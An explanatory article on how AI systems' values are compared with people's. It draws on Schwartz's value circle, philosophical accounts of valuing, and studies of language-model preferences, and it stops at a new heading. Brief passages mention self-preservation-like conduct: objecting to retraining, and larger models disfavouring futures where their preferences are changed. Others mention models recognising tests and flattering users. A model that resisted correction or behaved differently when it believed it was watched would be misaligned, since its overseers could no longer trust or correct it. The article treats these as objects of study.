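# Measuring how similar an AI system's values are to a person's

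## What is compared when a machine's values are set beside a person's?

Comparing a machine's values with a person's means finding out how far the two agree about what matters, what is right and which outcomes are better. Psychologists have long compared people's values, mostly with questionnaires, and researchers now give some of the same questionnaires to AI systems. The question applies to any sapient machine, meaning an artificial system that can reason, judge and choose, whether or not it has feelings. The evidence so far comes mainly from language models, which developers train to continue text and then to answer as an assistant.

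### One question, several levels of agreement

Ruth's family knows that her uncle has a few weeks to live. He doesn't know, and he has begun to plan a trip for next spring. A friend asks Ruth, her neighbour Tom and a machine whether the family should tell her uncle the truth.

All of them answer yes. Each has made a moral judgement, a verdict that an act is right, wrong or permissible, and their judgements agree. The friend then asks how they would go about it. Ruth would tell him today, while Tom and the machine would rather wait until he asks. These answers express preferences, which rank one option or outcome above another. Finally the friend asks why it matters. Ruth cannot bear deceit anywhere, at work or at home. Tom is thinking of the uncle's debts and unsigned will, and would happily keep quiet if the papers were in order. The machine keeps choosing the candid option across many questions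 on unrelated subjects. For Ruth, honesty is a value, something an agent treats as worth pursuing or protecting across many situations. Tom is candid for the sake of the family's security. The machine's pattern of answers looks more like Ruth's, though whether a machine can hold a value at all is a separate dispute.

The machine agrees with both people on the verdict, with Tom on the preference, and apparently with Ruth on the value. Whether it is more like Tom or Ruth depends on which of these levels we compare.

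Two people can also share a value but reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about a fact. Suppose Tom values honesty as much as Ruth does but says no because he thinks the shock would kill the uncle within days. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), a study of how people react when a chatbot tries to work out their values, distinguishes values (what someone considers important) from beliefs (what someone thinks is true) and preferences (what someone chooses over something else). A comparison that records only verdicts will mix all three together.

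Steinert (2023), in *Philosophy and Value*, draws a related distinction between evaluative concepts such as "good" and deontic concepts such as "ought", which guide action, and separates value from right and wrong. Ruth could think honesty is good and still judge it permissible to lie to a frightened man. Steinert also distinguishes what people value for its own sake from what they value as a means to something else, which is roughly how Ruth's candour differs from Tom's. These distinctions are not sharp, and Steinert concedes that even philosophers sometimes struggle to say what makes a claim moral.

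People can make the same choice because of different values. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues used a Dutch consultation on relaxing COVID-19 restrictions, in which citizens chose among policies and could add their reasons. One participant, who considered loneliness a bigger killer than the virus, wanted nursing homes to admit visitors again. Someone else could have chosen the same policy out of concern for personal freedom. Liscio and colleagues also point out that people's priorities depend on the setting. For example, a person may put freedom above safety in general but reverse the order in a pandemic. A general ranking of someone's values is therefore an imperfect guide to their answer in any one case.

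### Schwartz's circle of values

To compare agents on values, researchers need a list of values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed an influential one, and his *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003) set out a method for the European Social Survey, a recurring survey of people across the continent. Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values are more general than attitudes and norms, which usually concern particular acts or objects. Their relative importance also matters, because almost any act serves some values at the expense of others, and Schwartz holds that this trade-off guides what people do. Going to church, for example, may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of pleasure, novelty and independence.

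He derived ten basic values from people's biological needs, the requirements of social coordination, and the survival and welfare of groups. The table lists them in the order they appear on his circle, so the value in the last row is next to the value in the first. The final column shows the narrower values that he and others later divided them into.

| Higher-order group | Basic value | Central goal | Later subdivision |
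|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Thought; action |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | None |
| Between openness and self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | None |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Success by social standards | None |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, control of people and resources | Dominance; resources |
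| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Personal; societal |
| Conservation | Conformity | Restraint from upsetting others or breaking rules | Rules; interpersonal |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and ideas | None |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | Welfare of people close to oneself | Caring; dependability |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

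Neighbouring values on the circle are compatible, meaning that one action can serve both. The steps someone takes to gain wealth and authority (power) will often also advance her career (achievement). Values on opposite sides conflict. For example, pursuing personal success takes time that could be spent on people who need help. Self-enhancement is therefore opposite self-transcendence, and openness to change is opposite conservation. Schwartz reports this structure in samples from 67 nations, but *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* describes the results of systematic validation in China as inconsistent.

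The circle also predicts that if an attitude goes most strongly with one value, its link to the others should weaken step by step in both directions round the circle. Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* gives an example, using answers from more than 35,000 respondents to the 2002–3 European Social Survey on whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. People who valued tradition and conformity tended to disagree, while those who valued hedonism and universalism tended to agree. Values are therefore connected to moral judgements, but the connection is a tendency across many people, so knowing one person's values isn't enough to tell how that person will judge a question.

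Schwartz places honesty under benevolence and the avoidance of upsetting others under conformity, and these two values are close together on the circle. A relative who would tell the uncle and one who would spare him could therefore have nearly the same priorities overall and still disagree about what to do.

Finer divisions catch some of this. Schwartz had always described the circle as a continuum, like the circle of colours, which researchers can divide into as many segments as they find useful. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides it into nineteen and tests the result on 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. Besides the subdivisions in the table, it adds face (protecting one's public image), between security and power, and humility, between conservation and self-transcendence. Merging neighbouring values gives back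 the original ten. The finer distinctions can matter a good deal. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that the paper cites, people who valued a stable society were more likely to see immigration as harmful, but concern for one's own safety did not predict this view. Benevolence divides into being someone others can rely on and caring for their welfare. Ruth and Tom might score equally on benevolence even if she gives more weight to being reliable and he to caring, and the two can favour different choices at the uncle's bedside.

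Schwartz designed his list of ten values for people. When local researchers in 18 countries added items they thought it lacked, the additions fit the existing ten values. This doesn't mean the list would cover everything a machine might care about, since a machine has no biological needs and perhaps no group whose survival depends on it. Applying the list to a machine shows where the machine falls on human dimensions but would miss any concern outside them.

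### From portraits to a profile

Asking people to rate abstractions such as "equality" works badly with respondents with little schooling, so Schwartz designed a questionnaire made of short portraits. Each portrait describes what matters to a person without naming a value. One portrait for power describes someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents mark how much the person is like them, on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Schwartz deliberately asked how much the person is like the respondent, rather than how much the respondent is like the person. He thought the first question would keep respondents' attention on what the portrait contains, while the second would start them thinking about everything else that they are.

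The researcher turns the six answers into numbers and averages the answers that belong to each value. In the 21-item European version documented by GESIS, a German social science institute, 1 means "very much like me", so a low score means the value is important to the person unless the researcher reverses the scale. Researchers also correct for differences in how people use the scale, because some respondents recognise themselves in nearly every portrait and others in few. According to Schwartz, they most often do this in the statistical analysis, by entering each person's average over all the items as a control variable. Alternatively, he says, they can subtract that average from the person's answers, which is called centring and gives corrected scores that can be shown directly in one person's profile.

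Suppose that, on a scale with a top score of 6, Ruth averages 4.8 over the whole questionnaire and 5.5 on benevolence, while Tom averages 3.4 and 4.0. Their raw benevolence scores differ by 1.5 points. Centring subtracts each person's overall average, which leaves Ruth at +0.7 and Tom at +0.6, almost the same priority. The resulting list of scores is a value profile, a term that covers any list of an agent's scores on a fixed set of values or questions, including verdicts on moral dilemmas. A drawback of centring is that someone who cares intensely about everything and someone who cares mildly about everything can have identical profiles. Schwartz accepts this because behaviour is guided by trade-offs between values, which depend on their relative weight.

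These profiles are rough, at least for individuals. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports how consistently people answer items about the same value, where 1 is perfect consistency. The average is .57 for the 21-item version and .77 for the ten values in the 57-item version. Two or three items per value are enough to describe a country with thousands of respondents, but they give a much less reliable picture of Ruth. A comparison with one particular person needs either the longer form or repeated measurement.

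The questionnaire also changes. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the 20-item scale that the European Social Survey adopted for its 2025–26 round. Scores on the new scale are not directly comparable with scores on the old one, so a machine that answered the new items should be compared with people who answered them too. None of the 20 items mentions telling the truth. The closest describes a person for whom it is important to have the full confidence of acquaintances. A researcher could give Ruth, Tom and the machine the whole scale and still learn little about how they would treat the uncle.

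During interviews to test the new wording, Ukrainian refugees in Germany asked whether they should answer as the person they were before the war or the person they are today. Sommer and colleagues report that the instructions have since been changed to include the word "now". Even the person's values, then, are measured at a single point in time.

### What training adds on the machine's side

A language model acquires its dispositions through training, whereas a person's priorities come from temperament, upbringing and circumstance. Developers begin with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and a huge body of text. The network estimates which fragment of a word comes next, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual next fragment more probable. After a very large number of these steps, the model can continue a sermon, a court ruling or a family quarrel in almost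 any voice, so it has no settled position on questions such as whether to be candid with a dying uncle. Developers then train it on examples of how an assistant should answer. Next, people, or other models that apply written guidelines, rate its answers, and developers adjust the numbers again to make answers like the better-rated ones more likely. The effects spread to questions that were not in the training data, and the model ends up with tendencies to recommend, refuse or rank in certain ways. For example, it may favour candour with the uncle under many different wordings of the question. The original text, the raters' tastes and the developer's guidelines all influence these tendencies, and a user's instructions can shift them again.

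### Nearer than whom?

With a profile for each party, a researcher can measure how close the machine is to Ruth. That result means little without a human baseline, which is how close other people are to Ruth on the same questions and by the same formula. The baseline's exact form depends on the formula for similarity. The researcher needs both measurements to tell whether the machine or the other people are closer to her.

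The baseline matters because people's priorities already overlap so much. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value hierarchies across cultures*, compared the average order of values in many samples with an order common to cultures around the world. The correlation was at least .80 in 83% of the samples, where 1 would mean a perfect match. They concluded that a group's priorities must be compared with this common order to be read correctly. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, also found more consensus than disagreement across countries in three large datasets, the largest with 84,887 respondents in 62 countries. A machine that had learned only the common order would therefore score as very close to most populations.

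Both results concern groups, however, and averaging over a group removes much of what distinguishes its members, so individuals differ far more than group averages do. A machine with average values could well be closer to Ruth than Tom is, since Tom has peculiarities of his own, and still share none of the traits that set her apart. The result also depends on which other people the machine is compared with. Ruth's sister is probably harder for it to beat than a stranger from another continent.

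The phrase "shares human values" can mean several things. It may mean that the machine recognises the values on Schwartz's list, as nearly everyone does, including political opponents. It may also mean that the machine's priorities follow the order common among people, fall somewhere within the range that people cover, or match those of the person asking. A machine can satisfy one of these and fail another. For example, when two people give opposite answers to the same question, the machine's answer cannot agree with both.

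Some philosophers start from the disagreement among people. Iason Gabriel, whom Yun and colleagues quote, holds that the aim should be fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite wide variation in their moral beliefs. This proposal concerns how a machine should behave among people who disagree, so a machine could follow it faithfully without having values close to any one person's. The people who build AI systems also differ from the public. In a survey by Jakesch and colleagues, which Yun and colleagues also describe, AI practitioners put more emphasis on fairness, while the general public gave priority to safety, privacy and performance. A machine could therefore match the practitioners' priorities exactly and still not match the public's.

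## Does an AI system have values, and do its statements show them?

The AI system chose to be candid in the uncle's case, and it made similar choices on unrelated subjects. Whether this counts as valuing honesty depends on what it means to value something. Philosophers have proposed several accounts, and each requires different evidence from an AI system.

### Four accounts of valuing

David Lewis argued in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989) that to value something is to desire to desire it. A drug addict who hates his craving desires the drug without valuing it. For Lewis, something is a value for us if we would be disposed to desire to desire it after imagining it as fully as we could. On this account, to show that it values honesty, a machine would need to have preferences about its own preferences as well as reliably pick the candid answer. One sign of such preferences would be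 that it objected to retraining that would make it more willing to deceive.

Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson both distinguished the desires a person endorses from those the person merely has. In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt contrasted people, who want some of their desires and not others to move them, with a "wanton", who acts on whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one that is. Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is only another desire and has no special authority. He located a person's values in their judgements about what is worth doing. His example is a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racket but sees no value in doing it. If an AI system sometimes flatters a user when it could have been candid, Frankfurt and Watson would want to know whether it treats the flattery as a lapse, for instance by correcting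 itself before anyone complains.

Samuel Scheffler's "Valuing" (2010) treats valuing as a cluster of attitudes. Someone who values a thing believes that it is valuable, is prone to various emotions about it, regards those emotions as fitting, and tends to treat facts about it as reasons for action. If Ruth values honesty, she will be ashamed of her own lies and indignant at other people's. An AI system can write that it is ashamed, but this shows only that it can describe shame. To show that it values something in Scheffler's sense, researchers would have to find an internal state that has the same function as the emotion, and perhaps show that the system feels it.

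Donald Davidson thought we work out what someone believes, wants and means together, by looking for the combination that makes the person largely rational and consistent. Daniel Dennett held that a thing has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. By this standard, an AI system values honesty if honesty is part of the best overall explanation of what it does. That explanation would have to predict its choices better than a rival such as "it writes whatever the user seems to want to hear".

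Only Scheffler's account makes emotion part of valuing. Lewis rejected the idea that valuing is a feeling because the feelings that accompany it vary so much. Lewis's and Frankfurt's accounts do require desires, and philosophers dispute whether something that feels nothing can desire anything. If a desire is just a state that steers an agent towards a result, a machine without feelings could satisfy every account except Scheffler's. Nearly all the experiments so far study what models write and choose, so they are most relevant to Davidson's and Dennett's approach.

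### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's choices are consistent with one another, as those of an agent with consistent goals would be. They used a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the agent always prefers the outcome with the higher number. Such a function exists when the agent can compare any two outcomes and its preferences never form a circle, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea.

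The researchers compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed pairs of these to 23 models and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only the answer A or B. They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because models sometimes favour one letter.

A model does not always give the same answer twice. The researchers therefore treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ², which measures how much the utility fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

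$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a distance along the standard bell curve into a probability. Suppose the fall in poverty has an average utility of 1.5 and the kayak 0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. The difference is 1, the square root is also 1, and Φ(1) is about 0.84, so the model should choose the fall in poverty 84% of the time. A computer finds the averages and variances that best reproduce the recorded choices, and the researchers then test them on pairs that they had left out.

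The fit improved as models grew larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, compared with the 25% expected if each answer were a coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the utilities from activity inside the network, again with more success in larger models. They then asked open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

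Newer models give similar fits. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven of them, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

These choices clearly have an order, but it is less clear what the order shows. When a model has to answer with a single token (a word or fragment of a word), it selects the token by a rule that *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) identifies with a standard economic model of choice. We can therefore always read the model's internal scores on a single question as utilities. It is more informative that one set of utilities fits the model's answers across a great many questions. Even so, the model could be reproducing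 a ranking it learned from people, since almost everyone would put a fall in poverty above a kayak. On Dennett's view, the source of the ranking doesn't matter as long as the ranking also guides what the model does. The result for open questions suggests that it guides the model only in part.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model has just one ranking. If it does, and if its answers vary in the same random way for every outcome, its choices must obey a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if a model chooses the kayak over a horse 70% of the time and the horse over a parrot 80% of the time, it should choose the kayak over the parrot at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset it covers, and argues that the choices reflect several rankings.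 The violations are evidence against the simplest utility models, but weaker evidence against the one used by Mazeika and colleagues, which lets the variance differ from one outcome to another. A model whose answers about parrots were especially erratic could break the rule and still have a single ranking of outcomes by average utility.

One experiment in *Utility Engineering* comes close to providing the evidence that Lewis's account requires. The researchers added outcomes describing futures in which one of the model's preferences had flipped, then fitted the utilities again. The larger the model, the lower it tended to rank futures that reversed its strongest preferences. This is a preference about preferences, although the model expressed it only by answering A or B. Mazeika and colleagues note that the result doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

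### Changing the wording and the setting

An agent that values honesty should still favour it when someone asks the question differently. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. They report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini ranked the outcomes in much the same way throughout.

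Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, got a much less reassuring result with five models, again including GPT-4o. They took 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered and changed only the format. In one version they reversed the order of the answers, and in another they had the model reply with a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries, so reversing a list could move a model further than a typical country differs from the average.

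Khan and colleagues also had the models judge pairs of cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Requiring a model to explain its reasoning before it gave a rating changed the ratings significantly on three of six cultural dimensions. So did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites a similar finding by Rozen and colleagues, that how coherent a model's values look depends on how researchers elicit them.

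The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Mazeika and colleagues measured correlations, which ignore any shift that moves all the answers together. Their outcomes also ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid striking the Earth, and a change of wording is unlikely to change which of those an AI system prefers. Opinion questions offer a few neighbouring answers, so a small shift can change which one it picks. Khan and colleagues also didn't give people the reversed lists, so their comparison doesn't show how consistent Ruth or Tom would have been.

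The two teams disagree more directly about how GPT-4o values human lives. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from the model's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries. It valued them unequally when it had to favour one side, but chose "No preference" in every comparison when the answer scale included that option.

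Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a model facing a forced choice can still express indifference by always answering A, or always B, which averages to 50% once the researchers swap the options. If so, a preference that survives the swap is more than a side effect of the missing neutral answer. But a person who thinks all lives are equal might fall back on some trivial association when she has to pick one side, and we wouldn't conclude that she would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person. On the other hand, people also say that all lives count equally and then give mostly to victims close to home, so a model's neutral answer could just be politeness. The comparison is also inexact because Khan and colleagues averaged ratings instead of recalculating the exchange rates. To choose between these readings, we would need to see what the model does in tasks where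 the nationality of the people affected could influence its decisions.

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the setting on a much larger scale. They define a model's values as a latent and stable structure of preferences that its judgements reflect across diverse contexts. They put 242 items from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study, to 106 models and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. They presented each item with 625 different backgrounds, which combined economic conditions, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy, each at five levels of pressure. Every model therefore answered about 150,000 queries.

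The backgrounds changed the scores for power, stimulation and hedonism most, and hardly changed those for universalism and benevolence. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, most kinds of background had 10 to 14% less influence, but risk had 13% more. Equations that included the background and the reasoning explained 60% of the variation in the scores, averaged over the ten values, so much of the apparent inconsistency is predictable. People's priorities also depend on the setting, so a shift of this kind doesn't rule out that a model has a value. These models have a better claim to benevolence than to power if the test is simply whether a value persists across situations.

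This evidence has weaknesses. A model that habitually picked the most agreeable answer would also appear stably benevolent. And part of the argument for a stable core rests on a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted which emoji belonged with a tweet. Both were more consistent than accurate, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign of persistent inner leanings. But repeatedly guessing the wrong emoji shows a mistaken belief or a bad habit rather than a value.

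### From statements to actions

If a person praises honesty but lies whenever it suits him, we have reason to doubt his praise. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) looked for a similar mismatch between the values seven models stated and the actions they chose. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, health and religion, to make 132 scenarios, and paired each scenario with 56 values from Schwartz's work. For each pairing, a language model wrote one action that expressed the value and one that rejected it, for a total of 14,784 actions. The seven models stated how far they agreed with each value and, in a separate task, chose between the two actions.

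Shen and colleagues found that the models' stated values and chosen actions conflicted in 14 to 19% of cases. The match looks worse on the study's main measure, the F1 score, which ranged from 0.179 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.564 for GPT-4o-mini. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and the researchers estimate that random answers would score about 0.3. This is because the models agreed with most values, and the F1 score measures only how well their rejections (about 20 to 30% of answers) matched. If statements and actions had been unrelated, with that share of rejections in each, they would have conflicted in 32 to 42% of cases. For most of the models, stated values therefore predict choices, though with many exceptions.

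In the exceptions, GPT-3.5-turbo nearly always rejected a value and then chose the action that served it, while Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the reverse. Some of the mismatches are debatable. In a scenario about work in India, a model disagreed with "social power" and then chose the action of someone who makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. A manager who doesn't value power might do all of that. The models also only selected descriptions of actions, so the experiment compares two kinds of statement.

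Other studies look more closely at behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain outcomes, and inferred from the choices how they traded off one kind of error against another. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' own statements did. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) examined models that operate websites for a user. Telling the models what the user valued influenced their decisions, but whatever was prominent on the web page still influenced them too. The full title of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* refers to "a utility-behavior gap", which suggests that even a well-fitted utility function may not carry over to behaviour.

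A model's description of its own values is therefore weak evidence of how it will act, but the same is true of people. Psychologists have studied the gap between values and actions for decades, and Shen and colleagues cite research on recycling among students in Hong Kong. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared models and people directly, giving ten models and 47 people a 40-item version of Schwartz's portrait questionnaire and scenarios that called for a decision. In both groups, the values that participants endorsed matched the values in their decisions only to a limited extent. The human sample is small, but the result fits the older research. A gap of this kind is not enough to show that an agent has no values, since most people have a similar gap.

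The gap between stated values and behaviour may still have different causes in people and models. When Ruth lies despite valuing honesty, she is probably tired, frightened or tempted, and she may regret it afterwards. Her case fits Watson's distinction between what we judge worthwhile and what moves us at the time. A model's answer may change because someone has listed the options in a different order, which does not seem to involve temptation. We would learn more about models' values by finding out whether they treat such changes as lapses than by counting more mismatches. A fair comparison would match the model's statements with Ruth's statements and its choices with her choices. Comparing its polished self-description with her behaviour on a bad day would make the model look better than it is.

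### Values in ordinary conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied people's conversations with Claude, the assistant made by their company, Anthropic, whereas all the experiments above used questions written by researchers. They sampled 700,000 conversations from a single week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on interpretation than on fact. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model read the conversations and listed the values shown in the assistant's replies. The researchers counted as a value any normative consideration that appeared to influence a reply, and they made no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. The analysis produced 3,307 distinct values. Human reviewers who checked examples found that the labels described the conversation accurately 98.8% of the time.

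Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of these conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. Most other values were rare, and many appeared mainly in conversations about particular subjects. For instance, "healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately when users wanted relationship advice. The common values are much like those we would see in a good shop assistant at work, and we could learn little from them about what she cares about at home. The replies also often repeated values that the user had just expressed, which makes it harder to tell which values came from the AI itself.

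Claude's refusals may be more informative. It strongly resisted the user in 3% of the conversations, and it was more likely to express ethical values explicitly when it did. A value that an agent protects under pressure is more likely to be one of its guiding principles than a manner that pleases customers. However, the conversations in which Claude resisted typically involved requests that were likely to break Anthropic's rules of use, so it may have been applying a rule, as an employee can do without caring about the rule's purpose.

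The study also covers models that were several generations behind by autumn 2026. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 91% of the conversations, and other models from 2024 produced the rest. Huang and colleagues found very similar results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next release, but this is little evidence about the models that followed. The method should remain useful after the percentages are out of date. However, it could not yet compare Claude's values with its users' values, because the researchers recorded implied values for Claude and only explicitly stated ones for people.

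### Is the assistant playing a character?

A language model can write in almost any voice, so the kind assistant it presents might be just another character, whose values are not the model's own. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?*, a 2026 forum post, makes a version of this objection. According to the post, human empathy has two main origins. Our ancestors lived among relatives, whose survival helped spread their own genes, and our brains are similar enough that we feel some of the distress we see in others. The post argues that a model has neither origin, because developers train it to predict what a caring character would write and then reinforce that performance.

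In an analogy from the discussion under the post, a film producer sends an actor to shadow a man whose parent is dying, and after a week nobody can tell which of them is grieving. A doctor then offers a cure for a hundred thousand dollars. The son pays at once, though it is all he has. The actor refuses, because he was only doing a job. The analogy suggests testing whether the caring behaviour continues when it requires a sacrifice.

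One commenter replied that an actor has a life and interests of his own, whereas a network that has only learned to continue text has no default character behind the one it is writing. If such a network writes as an internet troll, there is no gentler character behind the troll. But when an assistant impersonates a troll at a user's request, one character is playing another. This reply makes the actor a poor model for the assistant itself, but it does not show that the assistant cares about anyone, because the visible character could lack values even with no other character behind it. The post also points out that developers go on to train models heavily on mathematics, programming and long tasks, which could give them aims unrelated to the caring character.

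The same commenter argued that character traits generalise. Narrow training can change a model's behaviour in many unrelated situations, as we would expect if training adjusts something like a personality. This is a stronger reply, because a disposition that shapes conduct across many situations is most of what psychologists mean by a value. Other commenters questioned the post's account of human kindness. By one estimate, two random members of a hunter-gatherer band would be only 1 or 2% related, yet people in such bands cooperated. The defence was that cooperation probably began among relatives and then spread.

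How much the origins matter depends on the account of valuing. On Scheffler's account, the missing emotions are a serious problem, whatever the cause. Davidson's and Dennett's accounts allow the same value to arise in different ways, as long as it explains what the agent does. On these accounts, the objection matters because it predicts that the model's care will fail in unfamiliar conditions, above all if the model gains real power over people. One commenter suggested testing this by giving models great freedom inside an elaborate video game, where failure would do no harm. Others answered that current models can often recognise a test. People pose a milder version of this problem, because they also behave better when they think someone is watching.

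For now, a value profile can only describe a particular model in a particular role. Khan and colleagues changed a model's ratings by calling it a career coach instead of a hiring manager, and Zhang and colleagues found that successive releases in the same family had different profiles. A report that a machine's values are close to Ruth's therefore needs to specify which release was tested and what instructions it had.

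## When do two agents share a value?

Even if a machine values honesty, by whichever account of valuing we accept, it may not share that value with Ruth. Her honesty and the machine's could differ in what they are about, what they are for and how far they extend. Philosophers and psychologists have suggested several tests for whether two agents share a value. The simplest is whether they reach the same verdict. For every test, we can find two agents who pass it and still seem to care about different things.

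### The same verdict

Ruth and Tom both said that the uncle should hear the truth, but Tom was thinking only of the unsigned will. In *Facts and Values*, the philosopher Charles Stevenson (1963) distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude, which helps to explain why a shared verdict can satisfy everyone and still leave such a difference in place. Doctors who give different causes for an illness disagree in belief, since their beliefs cannot both be true. Disagreement in attitude involves attitudes that cannot both be satisfied, as when two men want to dine at different restaurants. In either case, Stevenson adds, neither party is content to leave the other's view as it is.

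Most moral arguments involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In one of Stevenson's examples, a union says that workers ought to be paid more and the company says they ought not, and they also disagree about how much the cost of living has risen. The argument would end if the company came to favour the higher wage, even if it still rejected the union's figures, but it would continue if they agreed on the figures and the company still opposed the rise. Stevenson concludes that attitudes matter more than beliefs in such arguments, because attitudes determine which facts are relevant and when the argument ends.

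Suppose a company in a wage dispute changes its mind because it fears a strike, while the union thinks the workers deserve the money. The two now agree in attitude towards the wage, which is enough to settle the dispute but not enough for them to share a value.

Stevenson also warns against confusing an attitude with a belief about attitudes. Two people can disagree about whether most voters will favour a new tax while agreeing about the tax itself. Likewise, a machine that correctly reports how much Ruth values honesty agrees with her in belief about her attitudes, but it may not share those attitudes. A con man who has studied her carefully could give the same report without valuing honesty.

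### The same weight

A verdict on one case doesn't tell us how much an agent would give up for the value. Tom might be candid whenever candour is free. We could therefore compare how two agents trade honesty against other things, such as comfort. If an agent scores each option by adding up weighted amounts of honesty $h$ and comfort $c$, then

$$\text{score} = w_h h + w_c c$$

An agent that gives honesty a weight of 3 and another value a weight of 1 will always make the same choices as an agent with weights of 6 and 2, so only the ratio matters. Two agents value honesty equally if they trade it off against the other value at the same rate.

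Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, asks whether two people could face the same situation, acknowledge the same values in it and still reach different conclusions about what they ought to do, all things considered. Thomas's initial answer is that they could not, because people's reasons for acting depend on the values they see in the situation. Peter Winch thought there were exceptions. His example was Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, in which Captain Vere has a sailor hanged for killing an officer, although he thinks the man morally innocent. Winch took the considerations on both sides seriously and decided that he could not have condemned the sailor, but he denied that this made Vere wrong. If Winch is right, comparing two people's verdicts can suggest that their values differ when they are the same. A defender of Thomas's initial answer would say that Winch and Vere must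 have weighed something differently, since nothing else would explain their different verdicts.

Two agents can also have equal weights but different values. Imagine a shopkeeper who has worked out how much business each lie would lose him. By coincidence, his figures give the same exchange rates as Ruth's conscience, so he lies exactly when she would, even though he cares about his business rather than about honesty.

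### The same reasons

One way to define a shared value is to require that both agents value the thing for itself. Tiwald's *Shared Ends* defines shared ends roughly this way, as outcomes that two or more agents value independently of any further good. In a typical market exchange, each side treats the other's benefit as a means to its own, so they share no end. Members of a professional sports team want to win partly for its own sake and partly for their careers. Campaigners for a social cause may all want the same outcome for its own sake.

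The shopkeeper and Tom both fail this test. Tiwald also asks why someone adopted an end. Mary and Meihua are strangers who both want the Sharks to win. Each wants the victory for its own sake, and neither wants it because of the other, so their ends merely overlap. If a parent takes up a cause purely because their daughter loves it, the parent's end depends on concern for the daughter. What Tiwald calls intertwined ends fall between these cases. When a family moves to a town with better opportunities, for example, each member may want the move partly for the others' sake and partly for their own.

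Mary and Meihua share an end by Tiwald's definition, and they might enjoy each other's company at a victory parade, but only the team connects them. If Mary lost interest in hockey, Meihua would be just as enthusiastic as before, whereas the parent might lose interest if the daughter did.

Tiwald prefers the intertwined kind of sharing to adopting another's ends purely for the other's sake, though people often admire those who do the latter. He finds support in the Confucian philosopher Dai Zhen (1724–1777), who, unlike Kant, gave self-interest a proper place in ethics. Tiwald imagines a friend, Jiaying, who puts time into the friendship but would regret its end only for the other person's sake. Even if both friends felt this way, he argues, each would be treating herself as a means to the other's good. By this standard, a machine that wanted nothing for itself would make a poor friend, even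 if it were a good assistant.

### The same object

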